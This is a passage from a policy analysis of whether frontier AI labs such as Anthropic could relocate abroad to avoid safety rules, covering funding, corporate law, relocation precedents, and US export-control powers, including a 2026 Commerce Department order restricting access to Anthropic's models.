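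The figures are based on where the companies are, and many of their investors are in other countries. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, co-led Anthropic's February funding round. SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi helped launch OpenAI's Stargate programme, which planned to spend up to $500 billion in the United States by 2029. These foreign investors have invested in America because the labs are there. If OpenAI or Anthropic moved to another country that they trusted, they would probably invest some of their money there.

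Mistral and DeepSeek show that labs outside the United States can find funding. Mistral, the leading French lab, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, though American funds also took part. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. DeepSeek estimated that chip time for the final training run of its V3 model cost under $6 million, not counting research, staff and the purchase of the chips.

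Both labs built strong models on budgets far below those of the American leaders, but that is weak evidence that a large American lab could pay its bills from Paris. Mistral's €1.7 billion would have covered about a month of Anthropic's computing costs in mid-2026. Investors in Paris or Hangzhou can help a local rival grow long before they could support a lab of Anthropic's size.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

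Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026, and the market valued it at about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before the sale, lists its main office in San Francisco and its incorporation in Delaware. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits.

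The new shareholders couldn't make Anthropic leave the country to escape an expensive rule or stop it from leaving. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic warns that shareholders may find it hard to replace its directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. A move would therefore depend mainly on a few people whose lives and colleagues are in San Francisco.

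Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Such a company has less to fear from a rule that binds all its main competitors than from one that binds it alone. A federal rule would also cover OpenAI and Google, though not DeepSeek.

A company doesn't have to be American to list on Nasdaq. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion there in July 2026, and TSMC and ASML have had shares trading in New York since the 1990s. Anthropic could keep its listing if it moved to London. But it might lose its chance to join the S&P 500, which only includes companies that the index's managers class as American, and so miss out on investment from funds that buy every stock in the index. It would also have to tell shareholders about such a major decision,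 which would give regulators some warning.

### Is money the strongest anchor?

Money may be less of an obstacle to leaving than the sums involved suggest, at least for Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that, before the listing, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. At its mid-2026 rate of spending, the $131 billion would pay for almost six years of computing, even with no revenue.

The rate will rise. The minimums Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft average roughly $34 billion a year over their terms. SpaceXAI's capacity would add about $37 billion a year at the full rate, unless Anthropic cancelled. Together, these commitments would use up $131 billion in less than two years if no revenue came in.

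The arrangement depends on revenue. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $67 billion a year at that rate. Most of its bills are fixed, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If a chaotic move drove away half its customers for a year, Anthropic would lose about $34 billion of revenue and still owe its suppliers roughly $70 billion. It could survive that once, but it would have much less to spend while competing with OpenAI and Google.

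Cloud contracts therefore hold a lab in place more firmly than investors' money, which can cross borders and which Anthropic already has a lot of. But they do so mainly if the lab would lose access to the machines it is paying for by leaving, and a supplier seems unlikely to cut off such a large customer unless the US government told it to. The contracts also expire. Anthropic could leave SpaceXAI within months, whereas its agreement with Amazon lasts until 2036. A lab that planned to leave the US would first sign shorter contracts or contracts for capacity abroad. The evidence so far suggests that Anthropic isn't planning to leave, since its November amendment raised its minimum commitment to Google by almost $7 billion.

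### Labs inside a larger company

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams get their funding from their parent companies and can't leave them on their own. DeepMind already has its headquarters in London, but it depends on Google for money, chips and customers. An American rule covering companies that control AI development anywhere in the world would still apply to Google. To escape it, Google would have to move its own leadership abroad, which would disrupt its search, advertising and cloud businesses over a dispute that concerned only AI. Google could instead sell DeepMind to a foreign owner, but it would lose its most valuable AI models, and DeepMind would no longer have Google's chips.

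Even these parent companies now need capital markets. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). SpaceXAI belongs to SpaceX, which launches satellites for the US military and could hardly move its rocket business to another country to benefit its AI models.

A lab inside a multinational, like the multinationals in Glennon's study, can shift part of its work abroad. It can do so without finding a new lender or renegotiating a cloud contract, which gives it an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, for example, could hand a Californian project to a team in King's Cross and pay for it from the same budget.

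## Changes of legal home and headquarters compared with real relocation

An American company can reincorporate in another state with a decision by its board, usually a shareholder vote, and filings in two states. Moving its headquarters takes more effort. The best-known departures from California were mostly changes of legal home or headquarters, so they are weaker evidence about real relocation than they seem.

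### What the place of incorporation decides

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place where a company is incorporated governs relations among its shareholders, directors and managers. The New York Court of Appeals applied the doctrine in *Ezrasons, Inc. v Rudd* (2025). A New York firm that owned shares in Barclays, the British bank, sued the bank's directors in New York on the bank's behalf. English law allows only shareholders on the company's official register to bring such a suit, and the firm wasn't on it. The court applied English law because Barclays is incorporated in England, and dismissed the case. Courts defend the doctrine by arguing that a company would otherwise face conflicting demands from different states about how to run itself.

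The internal affairs doctrine covers only the company's internal relations. Open Casebook's *Choice of Entity* explains that contracts, injuries and taxes come under the law of the place where the activity occurs. A Delaware company with a factory in Ohio has to follow Ohio's employment law there, and California's consumer law when it sells to Californians.

California also claims some power over the internal affairs of companies incorporated elsewhere, through several statutes that *Busy Bees and Busybodies* (2012) describes. According to an article on JD Supra, one of them covers companies that do most of their business in California and have more than half of their voting stock held by Californians. Delaware's Supreme Court rejected that approach in 2005. The statute exempts companies listed on the main stock exchanges, so it wouldn't cover Anthropic now.

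### What a move to Texas or Nevada would change for a lab

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two states' laws on frontier AI, identify the largest developers by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. Neither depends on where a developer is incorporated, so a Delaware lab that reincorporated in Texas would have the same duties. Reincorporating also wouldn't change a lab's duties under an affirmative safety requirement that applied to training or sale. In the inequality for when moving is worthwhile, M is very small for reincorporation, but e is zero.

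Reincorporating would matter if shareholders wanted to sue the directors for neglecting safety. Delaware allows such suits when directors fail to oversee a serious risk. Boeing's directors settled one for $237.5 million in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes. In Nevada, directors are generally liable to the company only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowingly breaking the law. Since 2025, Texas has let public companies block these suits by anyone who owns less than 3% of the shares. At Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, 3% would be more than $50 billion. Reincorporating in either state could therefore weaken one of a lab's private incentives to take safety seriously, even though every public rule would still apply.

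A lab could escape one kind of safety duty by changing its legal home, namely a duty written into a state's company law. If Delaware adopted such a duty, it would bind Delaware corporations wherever they worked, and a lab could avoid it by reincorporating in Nevada.

Moving the headquarters changes a little more, because it affects where people can sue the company. In general, they can sue it over anything in the state where it is incorporated or has its main office. In any other state, they can sue only over matters connected with that state. If a lab moved its main office from San Francisco to Austin, someone its model harmed in Ohio could no longer sue it in California, but a Californian harmed at home still could.

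### Tesla

Tesla's move to Texas is weaker evidence that regulation drives companies out than it appears, because the company kept much of its workforce in California. Elon Musk had attacked California for "overregulation, overlitigation, overtaxation". He moved to Texas himself and moved Tesla's headquarters there in 2021, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk, Gavin Newsom announce Tesla's new engineering HQ in California*. But in 2022 the company still had 47,000 employees in California, 37% of its worldwide total, CleanTechnica (2023) reports.

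In February 2023, Musk returned to Palo Alto to open what Governor Gavin Newsom's office called Tesla's global engineering and AI headquarters (*Governor Newsom Welcomes New Tesla Global Engineering and AI HQ in California*, 2023). Tesla expected 1,400 people to work there and was advertising hundreds of engineering jobs in the city, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Sets Up California Base in Walk Back From Musk's Bashing* (2023). Musk described Tesla as "a California–Texas company".

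The 47,000 include thousands of factory workers in Fremont, so the new office is better evidence about engineers than the total. Tesla doesn't publish how many engineers it has in each state, and some may have moved to Austin since. Texas did gain a car factory and, in 2024, a large cluster of AI chips. The frontier labs have a similar arrangement, with researchers in the Bay Area and computing in states with more land and power.

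Tesla changed its legal home for a different reason. In January 2024, a Delaware judge struck down Musk's $56 billion pay package after a shareholder sued, and that June Tesla's shareholders voted to reincorporate in Texas. A dispute over what a board may pay its chief executive is an internal affair, so changing states could affect how a court would treat a future one. Tesla later adopted the 3% threshold for shareholder suits.

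Neither move put Tesla beyond the reach of Californian regulators, because it still sold cars to Californians. In December 2025, when Tesla was already incorporated and headquartered in Texas, California's motor vehicle department found that it had misled customers with the name "Autopilot" and threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars in California.

### SpaceX, X and xAI

Musk's other companies followed a similar pattern. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas soon after the pay ruling, and its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) describes it as a Texas corporation. In July 2024, Musk announced that SpaceX and X, formerly Twitter, would also move their headquarters from California to Texas. He blamed a new California law that stopped schools from requiring staff to tell parents about a child's gender identity. X then closed its San Francisco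 office but told the staff there to move to San Jose and Palo Alto, both also in California.

SpaceX now owns X and Musk's AI lab, xAI, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). The lab, also called SpaceXAI, has always had its main office in the Bay Area. Its Palo Alto base gives SpaceX access to Silicon Valley's technical talent, according to CoStar's *Inside the real estate supporting SpaceX's growth ambitions*. CRE Daily's *SpaceX IPO Puts Its US Expansion Real Estate in Focus* reports that the lab has nearly 200,000 square feet there and nearly 900,000 in three data centres around Memphis.

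| Company | Incorporation | Headquarters | Main research or engineering sites | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Texas, since 2024 | Austin, Texas | Palo Alto; also Austin | Austin |
| SpaceX | Texas, since 2024 | Starbase, Texas | Texas, California and Washington state | Through xAI |
| X | Nevada, since 2023 | Bastrop, Texas | San Jose and Palo Alto | Through xAI |
| xAI | Formed in Nevada, 2023 | Palo Alto | Palo Alto | Memphis area |

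Even SpaceX hasn't left California entirely. Its amended share prospectus (S-1/A) lists Musk's address as Starbase but finance chief Bret Johnsen's as the old headquarters in Hawthorne, near Los Angeles.

Of the four companies, xAI is the most relevant to frontier labs. Musk founded it after he moved to Texas and fell out with California's government, and it had no staff to relocate. He could have put its researchers in Austin, beside Tesla's headquarters, but he chose Palo Alto. This suggests that he valued the local researchers more than he disliked the state. But it is one founder's decision, made before California had a law on frontier AI, so it can't show what he would do under an approval rule.

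### How many jobs follow a headquarters

Headquarters moves are fairly common. Strauss-Kahn and Vives (2009) followed about 30,000 American headquarters and found that roughly 5% moved each year between 1996 and 2001. There is much less independent evidence on how many other jobs follow. Boeing's 2001 headquarters move from Seattle to Chicago involved about 500 head-office jobs, while tens of thousands of people continued to build aircraft around Seattle.

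*PROP 40*, from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, argues that a founder who leaves a state doesn't take existing jobs along, but that the company's later growth goes to the new state. It cites Tesla and the software company Oracle. Tesla's Austin factory fits the argument, but its Palo Alto engineering office doesn't. For a frontier lab, a changed address on its filings would reveal little about the important question, which is where it would put new research teams over the following five or ten years.

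### Moving the legal parent abroad

American companies have also moved their legal homes to other countries, mostly to save tax. Until 2018, the United States taxed American companies on their worldwide profits at up to 35%, and a company counted as American if its parent was incorporated there. A company could therefore put its American business under a new parent in Bermuda or Ireland, a move tax lawyers call an inversion. McDermott, an engineering company based in New Orleans, moved its parent to Panama in the early 1980s, and a few dozen large firms followed in later decades.

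Inversions usually moved very little of the business. Medtronic, a Minnesota company that makes pacemakers, moved its legal home to Ireland in 2015 by merging with a smaller company, Covidien. Its top managers still ran it from Minneapolis, and it still needed approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before it could sell its devices to Americans. This approval process is the closest parallel to an affirmative safety requirement.

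Congress and the Treasury then made inversions harder. Since 2004, the United States has taxed the new foreign parent as an American company if the old company's shareholders own at least 80% of it. The rule exempts groups with substantial business in the new country, which the Treasury now defines as at least a quarter of their employees, pay, assets and income. In 2016, the drug company Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with Ireland-based Allergan two days after the Treasury tightened the rules again. The following year, Congress cut the corporate tax rate to 21%, which removed much of the remaining motive for inversions. *Coming to America* (Hollender, Spinowitz and Fackler, 2026) reports renewed interest in moving parent companies into the United States.

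A frontier lab would struggle to meet these tests. To use the exception, a lab with 5,000 employees would need at least 1,250 of them in Britain, for example, along with a quarter of its assets, most of which may be in American data centres. Otherwise it would have to merge with a foreign company worth more than a quarter as much as itself, so that the foreign company's owners held over 20% of the merged company. Anthropic, valued at $1.75 trillion, would need a partner worth more than $437 billion, whereas Mistral was worth about €12 billion in September 2025.

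A lab that failed both tests could create a foreign parent, but it would still pay US tax as an American company. Its American shareholders could also owe tax on the rise in value of their shares, even if they hadn't sold any. A founder whose $10 billion of stock had cost almost nothing could owe at least $2 billion. These rules make a foreign legal home expensive, but they wouldn't stop a lab from opening laboratories abroad under its American parent.

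### A German start-up that moved back

Langdock, a German start-up that gives businesses access to AI models, moved its parent company from the United States to Germany in September 2026. Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) calls the move "highly unusual" and puts its cost in the millions. According to Steiger's *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?* (2026), a new German holding company took over the shares of Langdock's operating company from the American parent. The operating company was already German and still runs the service, largely on American computing infrastructure and AI models.

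Steiger, a Swiss lawyer, had reported in June that an American company owned all of Langdock, which was awkward for a business that sells itself as European. Langdock now advertises its new structure with the slogan "From Europe, for the World". It seems to have made the change to reassure customers, not to escape a rule. If a small start-up spent millions without moving its operations, a company the size of Anthropic would presumably pay far more for the same change on paper.

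### The billionaires who left California

Founders can also move without their companies. Proposition 40, on California's ballot in November 2026, would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of anyone with more than $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. The healthcare union behind the measure filed it only 77 days before that date.

In *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax*, Munis (2026) counted six of the state's 214 billionaires whose departures before the deadline were widely reported. They included Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the investor Peter Thiel and Uber's former chief executive Travis Kalanick. The six also included the film director Steven Spielberg, whose representative said he had long planned to move closer to his family. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly left after the deadline.

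The Hoover Institution says the departures removed $536 billion, or close to 30% of the wealth that the state could have taxed. This is compatible with fewer than 3% of the billionaires leaving, because Page and Brin alone were worth about $500 billion. Bove (2026), in *Even if every California billionaire left tomorrow, it would take 25 years*, cites economists who found that the number of billionaires living in California rose from 239 in January to 253 in May. That increase doesn't show that few people left, since a strong stock market can create billionaires faster than others move away.

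It is also unclear how completely some of them left. Supporters of the tax argued that nobody could properly change their legal residence in 77 days. Munis reported that Brin had gone to Miami, while ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026) found that his political donations listed Reno, Nevada.

The companies mostly stayed. Google kept its headquarters in Mountain View, and Meta stayed in Menlo Park. The exception in Munis's account is Craft Ventures, David Sacks's investment firm, which moved to Austin when he left. An investment firm has few employees and no laboratories. California's tax on corporate profits wouldn't have changed much, because it depends on a company's sales in the state, not on where its owners live.

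Page would have owed about $13 billion in tax, and he could avoid it without persuading any engineers to follow him. Few people have a stronger financial reason to change their address, yet most of the billionaires appear to have stayed. Some may have expected the measure to fail, and others paid to defeat it. Brin gave $102 million, less than 1% of what he might have owed, to the main opposing group, which raised $333.1 million in all. LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. When the Associated Press called the result, 53.8% of the votes counted were against the tax, according to Inquisitr's *California voters reject Prop 40's 5% billionaire tax, AP projects* (2026). A lab facing an expensive safety rule could likewise decide to spend heavily on politics long before it looked for offices in another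 country.

### What each move costs and which rules it escapes

A safety rule that covers training or sale would still apply to a lab after any of the first four moves in this table, because none of them changes where the lab trains or sells its models.

| Move | Main cost | How often it happens | Rules it escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reincorporation in another state | Legal fees and usually a shareholder vote | Occasionally among large companies, including Tesla and SpaceX in 2024 | The old state's company law, including its rules on suing directors |
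| Headquarters to another state | New offices and the transfer of some managers | About 5% of US headquarters a year in 1996–2001 | Rules tied to the main office, and some lawsuits unconnected with the old state |
| Founder's home to another state | Personal upheaval and a possible dispute over residence | Six of 214 Californian billionaires before the 2026 cut-off | State taxes on the founder |
| Legal parent to another country | Millions for Langdock; possibly billions in shareholders' tax for a large lab | A few dozen large US firms since the early 1980s | US company law, and some US tax if the company passes the ownership or business test |
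| Research staff, leadership and control of training to another state | Output lost by leaving the cluster, and staff who refuse to go | No established frontier lab so far | The old state's rules on development, but not federal rules or rules on sale |
| Research staff, leadership and control of training to another country | The same losses, plus visas and perhaps new data centres | No established frontier lab so far | US rules on development if the training moves too, but not rules on sale |

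## How the US government could stop a lab from leaving

A lab willing to accept every drawback described so far might still need the government's permission to leave. Anders Woodruff of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argued in February 2026 that the president could use existing laws to block a frontier company's departure, and probably would. Four months later, the Commerce Department used one of those laws against Anthropic, although the company wasn't trying to leave.

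### Powers over chips, money and suppliers

The Commerce Department imposes export controls through the Export Administration Regulations, which it issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The president can have the regulations changed without a vote in Congress. An export doesn't have to involve a sale, so a lab that shipped its own chips from Texas to Norway would be exporting them. Shipments to close allies need no licence today, but the department could require one as soon as it learned that a lab planned to move its chips. Woodruff doubts that a lab could smuggle them out. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but he thinks a frontier lab would need to move millions, from data centres that officials could easily watch.

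The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president freeze property and forbid transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, but only after he declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. A dispute between the government and a San Francisco company wouldn't meet these conditions by itself. But a lab that moved to Toronto would have to rent offices from a Canadian landlord and send money to a Canadian subsidiary, and the president could try to forbid both.

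Woodruff expects that losing American control of frontier AI would count as the kind of threat IEEPA requires. He notes that the government has already used the law to restrict American investment in chips abroad. A court had recently ruled against the tariffs President Trump imposed under IEEPA, but Woodruff thinks that ruling matters little here because tariffs are taxes, unlike bans on transactions.

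Both laws would also bind the companies a departing lab relies on. An American cloud provider or shipping firm that helped with a forbidden move would itself be breaking the law. Foreign chipmakers depend on American equipment and software, so the government could threaten to cut off any that kept supplying the lab. Nearly every large foreign bank does business in the United States and would probably drop the lab as a customer to protect that business. Wilful violations of either law carry up to 20 years in prison, so the lab's executives would be taking a personal risk.

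Woodruff accepts that employees could still leave with their own money. He doubts that they could compete with the remaining American labs using what they remembered but without their old employer's model weights or most of its chips. He also thinks it seems impossible to leave in secret, because hundreds or thousands of people would have to know about the plan.

All these powers are discretionary, so the argument depends on whether a president would use them. Woodruff compares a frontier lab leaving to the weapons maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. He expects front-page coverage, fear that other companies would follow, and pressure on the president to act within days. As evidence of political will, he cites the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and the government's purchase of a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel.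 He thinks Washington would also block a move to an ally, perhaps by prosecuting the lab's leaders and cutting off its American cloud services instead of punishing the host country. This would be easier than nationalising the lab, which would probably require an act of Congress.

No frontier lab has tried to leave, so the view that a president would stop one is a prediction. If legislators believe it, a lab's threat to move abroad loses most of its force in negotiations over a safety rule.

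### Objections to the argument

No published US rule today requires a licence to send a frontier model to Britain. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule covered model weights, but nobody ever enforced it. Woodruff wrote that taking a lab's intellectual property abroad would be illegal, and critics were right in practice to object that no export rule covered weights. The gap matters because the files are easy to move. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could send across the Atlantic in under half an hour.

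The government would therefore have to act before the lab copied anything, but it could act quickly. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on that company. A move would take months to prepare, so officials would probably have time to send the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export law among the parts of an AI model that such law might control, since they are the technology itself.

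IEEPA is a weaker legal basis for controlling weights. The Berman Amendment stops the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", a term that arguably covers AI models (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech. If they are, the Constitution could limit controls under either law.

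Another objection is that a lab could move its leadership to Europe and keep renting data centres in Texas. That might work if the US government tolerated the move, but it wouldn't protect the lab if the government ordered the lab's cloud suppliers to cut it off.

Critics also asked why a government that was letting Nvidia sell chips to China would stop a lab from moving to Canada. Woodruff answers that chip sales benefit American companies and can make foreign buyers depend on them, whereas a lab's departure would do neither. The government can also stop the sales later, but it would struggle to bring a lab back. Events since then support him. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its chip rules and threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export system. A host country would have to consider whether it might face similar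 penalties for hosting a lab that had defied the US government.

Staff are largely free to leave for jobs abroad. The founders of Mistral came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and the US government didn't object when they started a French competitor. But they were already working in Paris, so their case is weak evidence of how it would respond to a mass departure from San Francisco. The government has restricted people's work abroad before. In October 2022, it required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. No similar rule covers AI researchers who take jobs in Britain or France, and Woodruff thinks a mass exodus would be more likely to prompt one than the small number of departures now.

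Some critics go further than Woodruff and say that no country could take a lab in. They argue that any country with enough money either belongs to a rival bloc or depends too heavily on the United States to protect a lab from the US government. Canada, for example, could hardly risk its trade with the United States. Woodruff replies that a country with very advanced AI might become more independent, and that Saudi Arabia could be an option if a lab found the money. But the lab would need protection from the day it announced its move, long before its future models could strengthen its host. Even the host's support might not be enough. Large European companies such as Total pulled out of Iran after the United States restored sanctions in 2018, even though their own governments opposed the sanctions.

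### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration began over military contracts, not a safety law. This account comes mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In fall 2025, the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude's use and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that Claude wasn't safe for either.

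On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military supply chain and shut it out of government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide its services. Three days later, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth's department barred defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

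That ban pressured suppliers in the way Woodruff describes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have defence contracts, so the ban, read literally, would have made them choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest cloud customers.

The courts were slow to settle the matter. In April, an appeals court hearing a parallel case refused to suspend the supply-chain label. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's need for AI during a war. On 27 August, the district court ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the ban on contractors went beyond what Congress had authorised. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that the government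 would probably fight the ruling.

The dispute with Anthropic is mixed evidence on whether the government would try to stop a lab from leaving. Trump wrote that the country didn't need Anthropic, which gives little reason to think he would fight to keep it. But in the same week his defence secretary considered forcing the company to work for the military, and the department kept negotiating with it afterwards. Officials who wanted to punish Anthropic still wanted its models, so they might well have tried to stop it from taking them abroad.

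### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its most powerful model. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. Officials believed that users could get around the safeguards and misuse the technology.

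The letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model. This covered people outside the United States and those inside it who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Both were off by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable fiasco*.

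| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign persons; Anthropic disables it worldwide | Same |
| 26 June | No change | Licence waived for approved partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn |
| 1 July | Access restored worldwide | Access restored |

The two sides disagreed about whether the letter was justified. David Sacks, by then no longer Trump's AI adviser, said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic called the weakness narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and said other companies' public models could do the same things. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in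 law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). That information might allow it to comply with a similar order in future without shutting out Americans.

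Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it also trained a new safeguard and promised the government earlier access to important models, as well as computing power for testing. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

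### Why lawyers called the order novel

The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

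The department had often used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world. A rule about military intelligence in a few named countries was an odd basis for cutting off all foreign nationals.

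The letter also treated use of a model as an export. If a lab in San Francisco gives controlled technology to an Indian engineer, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. But this rule applies only if the lab releases the technology to her, and a customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code.

The Commerce Department had long held that using software over the internet was not an export. Mayer Brown cites three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that members thought it lacked that power. Harvard Law Review notes that the rule on deemed exports also excludes the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the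 source code from it.

The government could plausibly reply that access may give away some of the technology, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train a model that imitates it. It could also argue that the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could cover some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack. Rozenshtein thinks these arguments make the legal framework at least plausible, but he doubts that they justify a ban on all foreign access.

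No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Its law firm, Spencer Fane, explains in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case once it regained access.

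These doubts are about whether using a model from abroad is an export, and they would help a departing lab less than they might have helped Anthropic's customers. A lab that sent its model's weights to a computer in London would be transferring the technology itself, so the government would have a much stronger case for requiring a licence.

### Offers from Britain and Austria

Foreign governments saw both disputes as an opportunity. In April, British officials drafted proposals for Anthropic that ranged from a bigger London office to a second stock market listing there, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. The prime minister's office supported the work, and officials planned to present the proposals when Amodei visited in late May. The reported proposals didn't include moving Anthropic's headquarters.

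In late June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, asking her to explore the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He promised legal certainty, market access and capital. The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that Pröll didn't explain how this would work and that he expected people to doubt that it could. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

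Anthropic doesn't appear to have accepted Austria's invitation. It took more office space in London, and in October it opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government there on AI safety and model testing (Constantin, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, 2026). It kept its headquarters in San Francisco while expanding abroad. Relations with the White House had improved enough by September for Trump to plan a dinner with Amodei, according to Euronews' *Trump to dine with Anthropic chief Amodei despite months of conflict* (2026).

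### Would the same powers stop a departure?

The government can act quickly. Anthropic lost its newest products within hours of receiving the June order by letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that such a letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He has warned that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate before releasing a model (S&P Global, 2026).

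But the order restricted access to a model, and no lab was trying to move. Anthropic also had good reasons to settle quickly, since it had just filed confidentially to sell shares and was losing customers' goodwill every day. Its compliance doesn't show that the order would have survived in court, or that a lab determined to leave would have given in.

Controls meant to stop a lab from leaving would in some ways be easier to maintain than the June order. That order cut off paying customers around the world, and Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. The government could instead restrict only the lab's weights and chips. Customers could still use models hosted in American data centres, so fewer people would press the government to lift the restrictions.

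The government could enforce export controls more easily on chips than on model weights. The R Street Institute argues that such controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and the government's attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s largely failed. Once a copy of a model is abroad, customs officers can't retrieve it. But the government would have more leverage over a frontier lab than over an anonymous smuggler, because the lab's executives are well known, many of them have homes and fortunes in the United States, and the lab would still need American chips to train its next model.

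A gradual move would be harder to stop, because each new hire in London and each new data centre in France would be lawful by itself. The June order suggests one way to stop it. While the order applied, Anthropic's British staff couldn't use its best models even at work. A lasting control on weights could likewise make a foreign research office nearly useless for frontier work unless Washington granted a licence. The Biden administration tried another method, a since-repealed rule requiring companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

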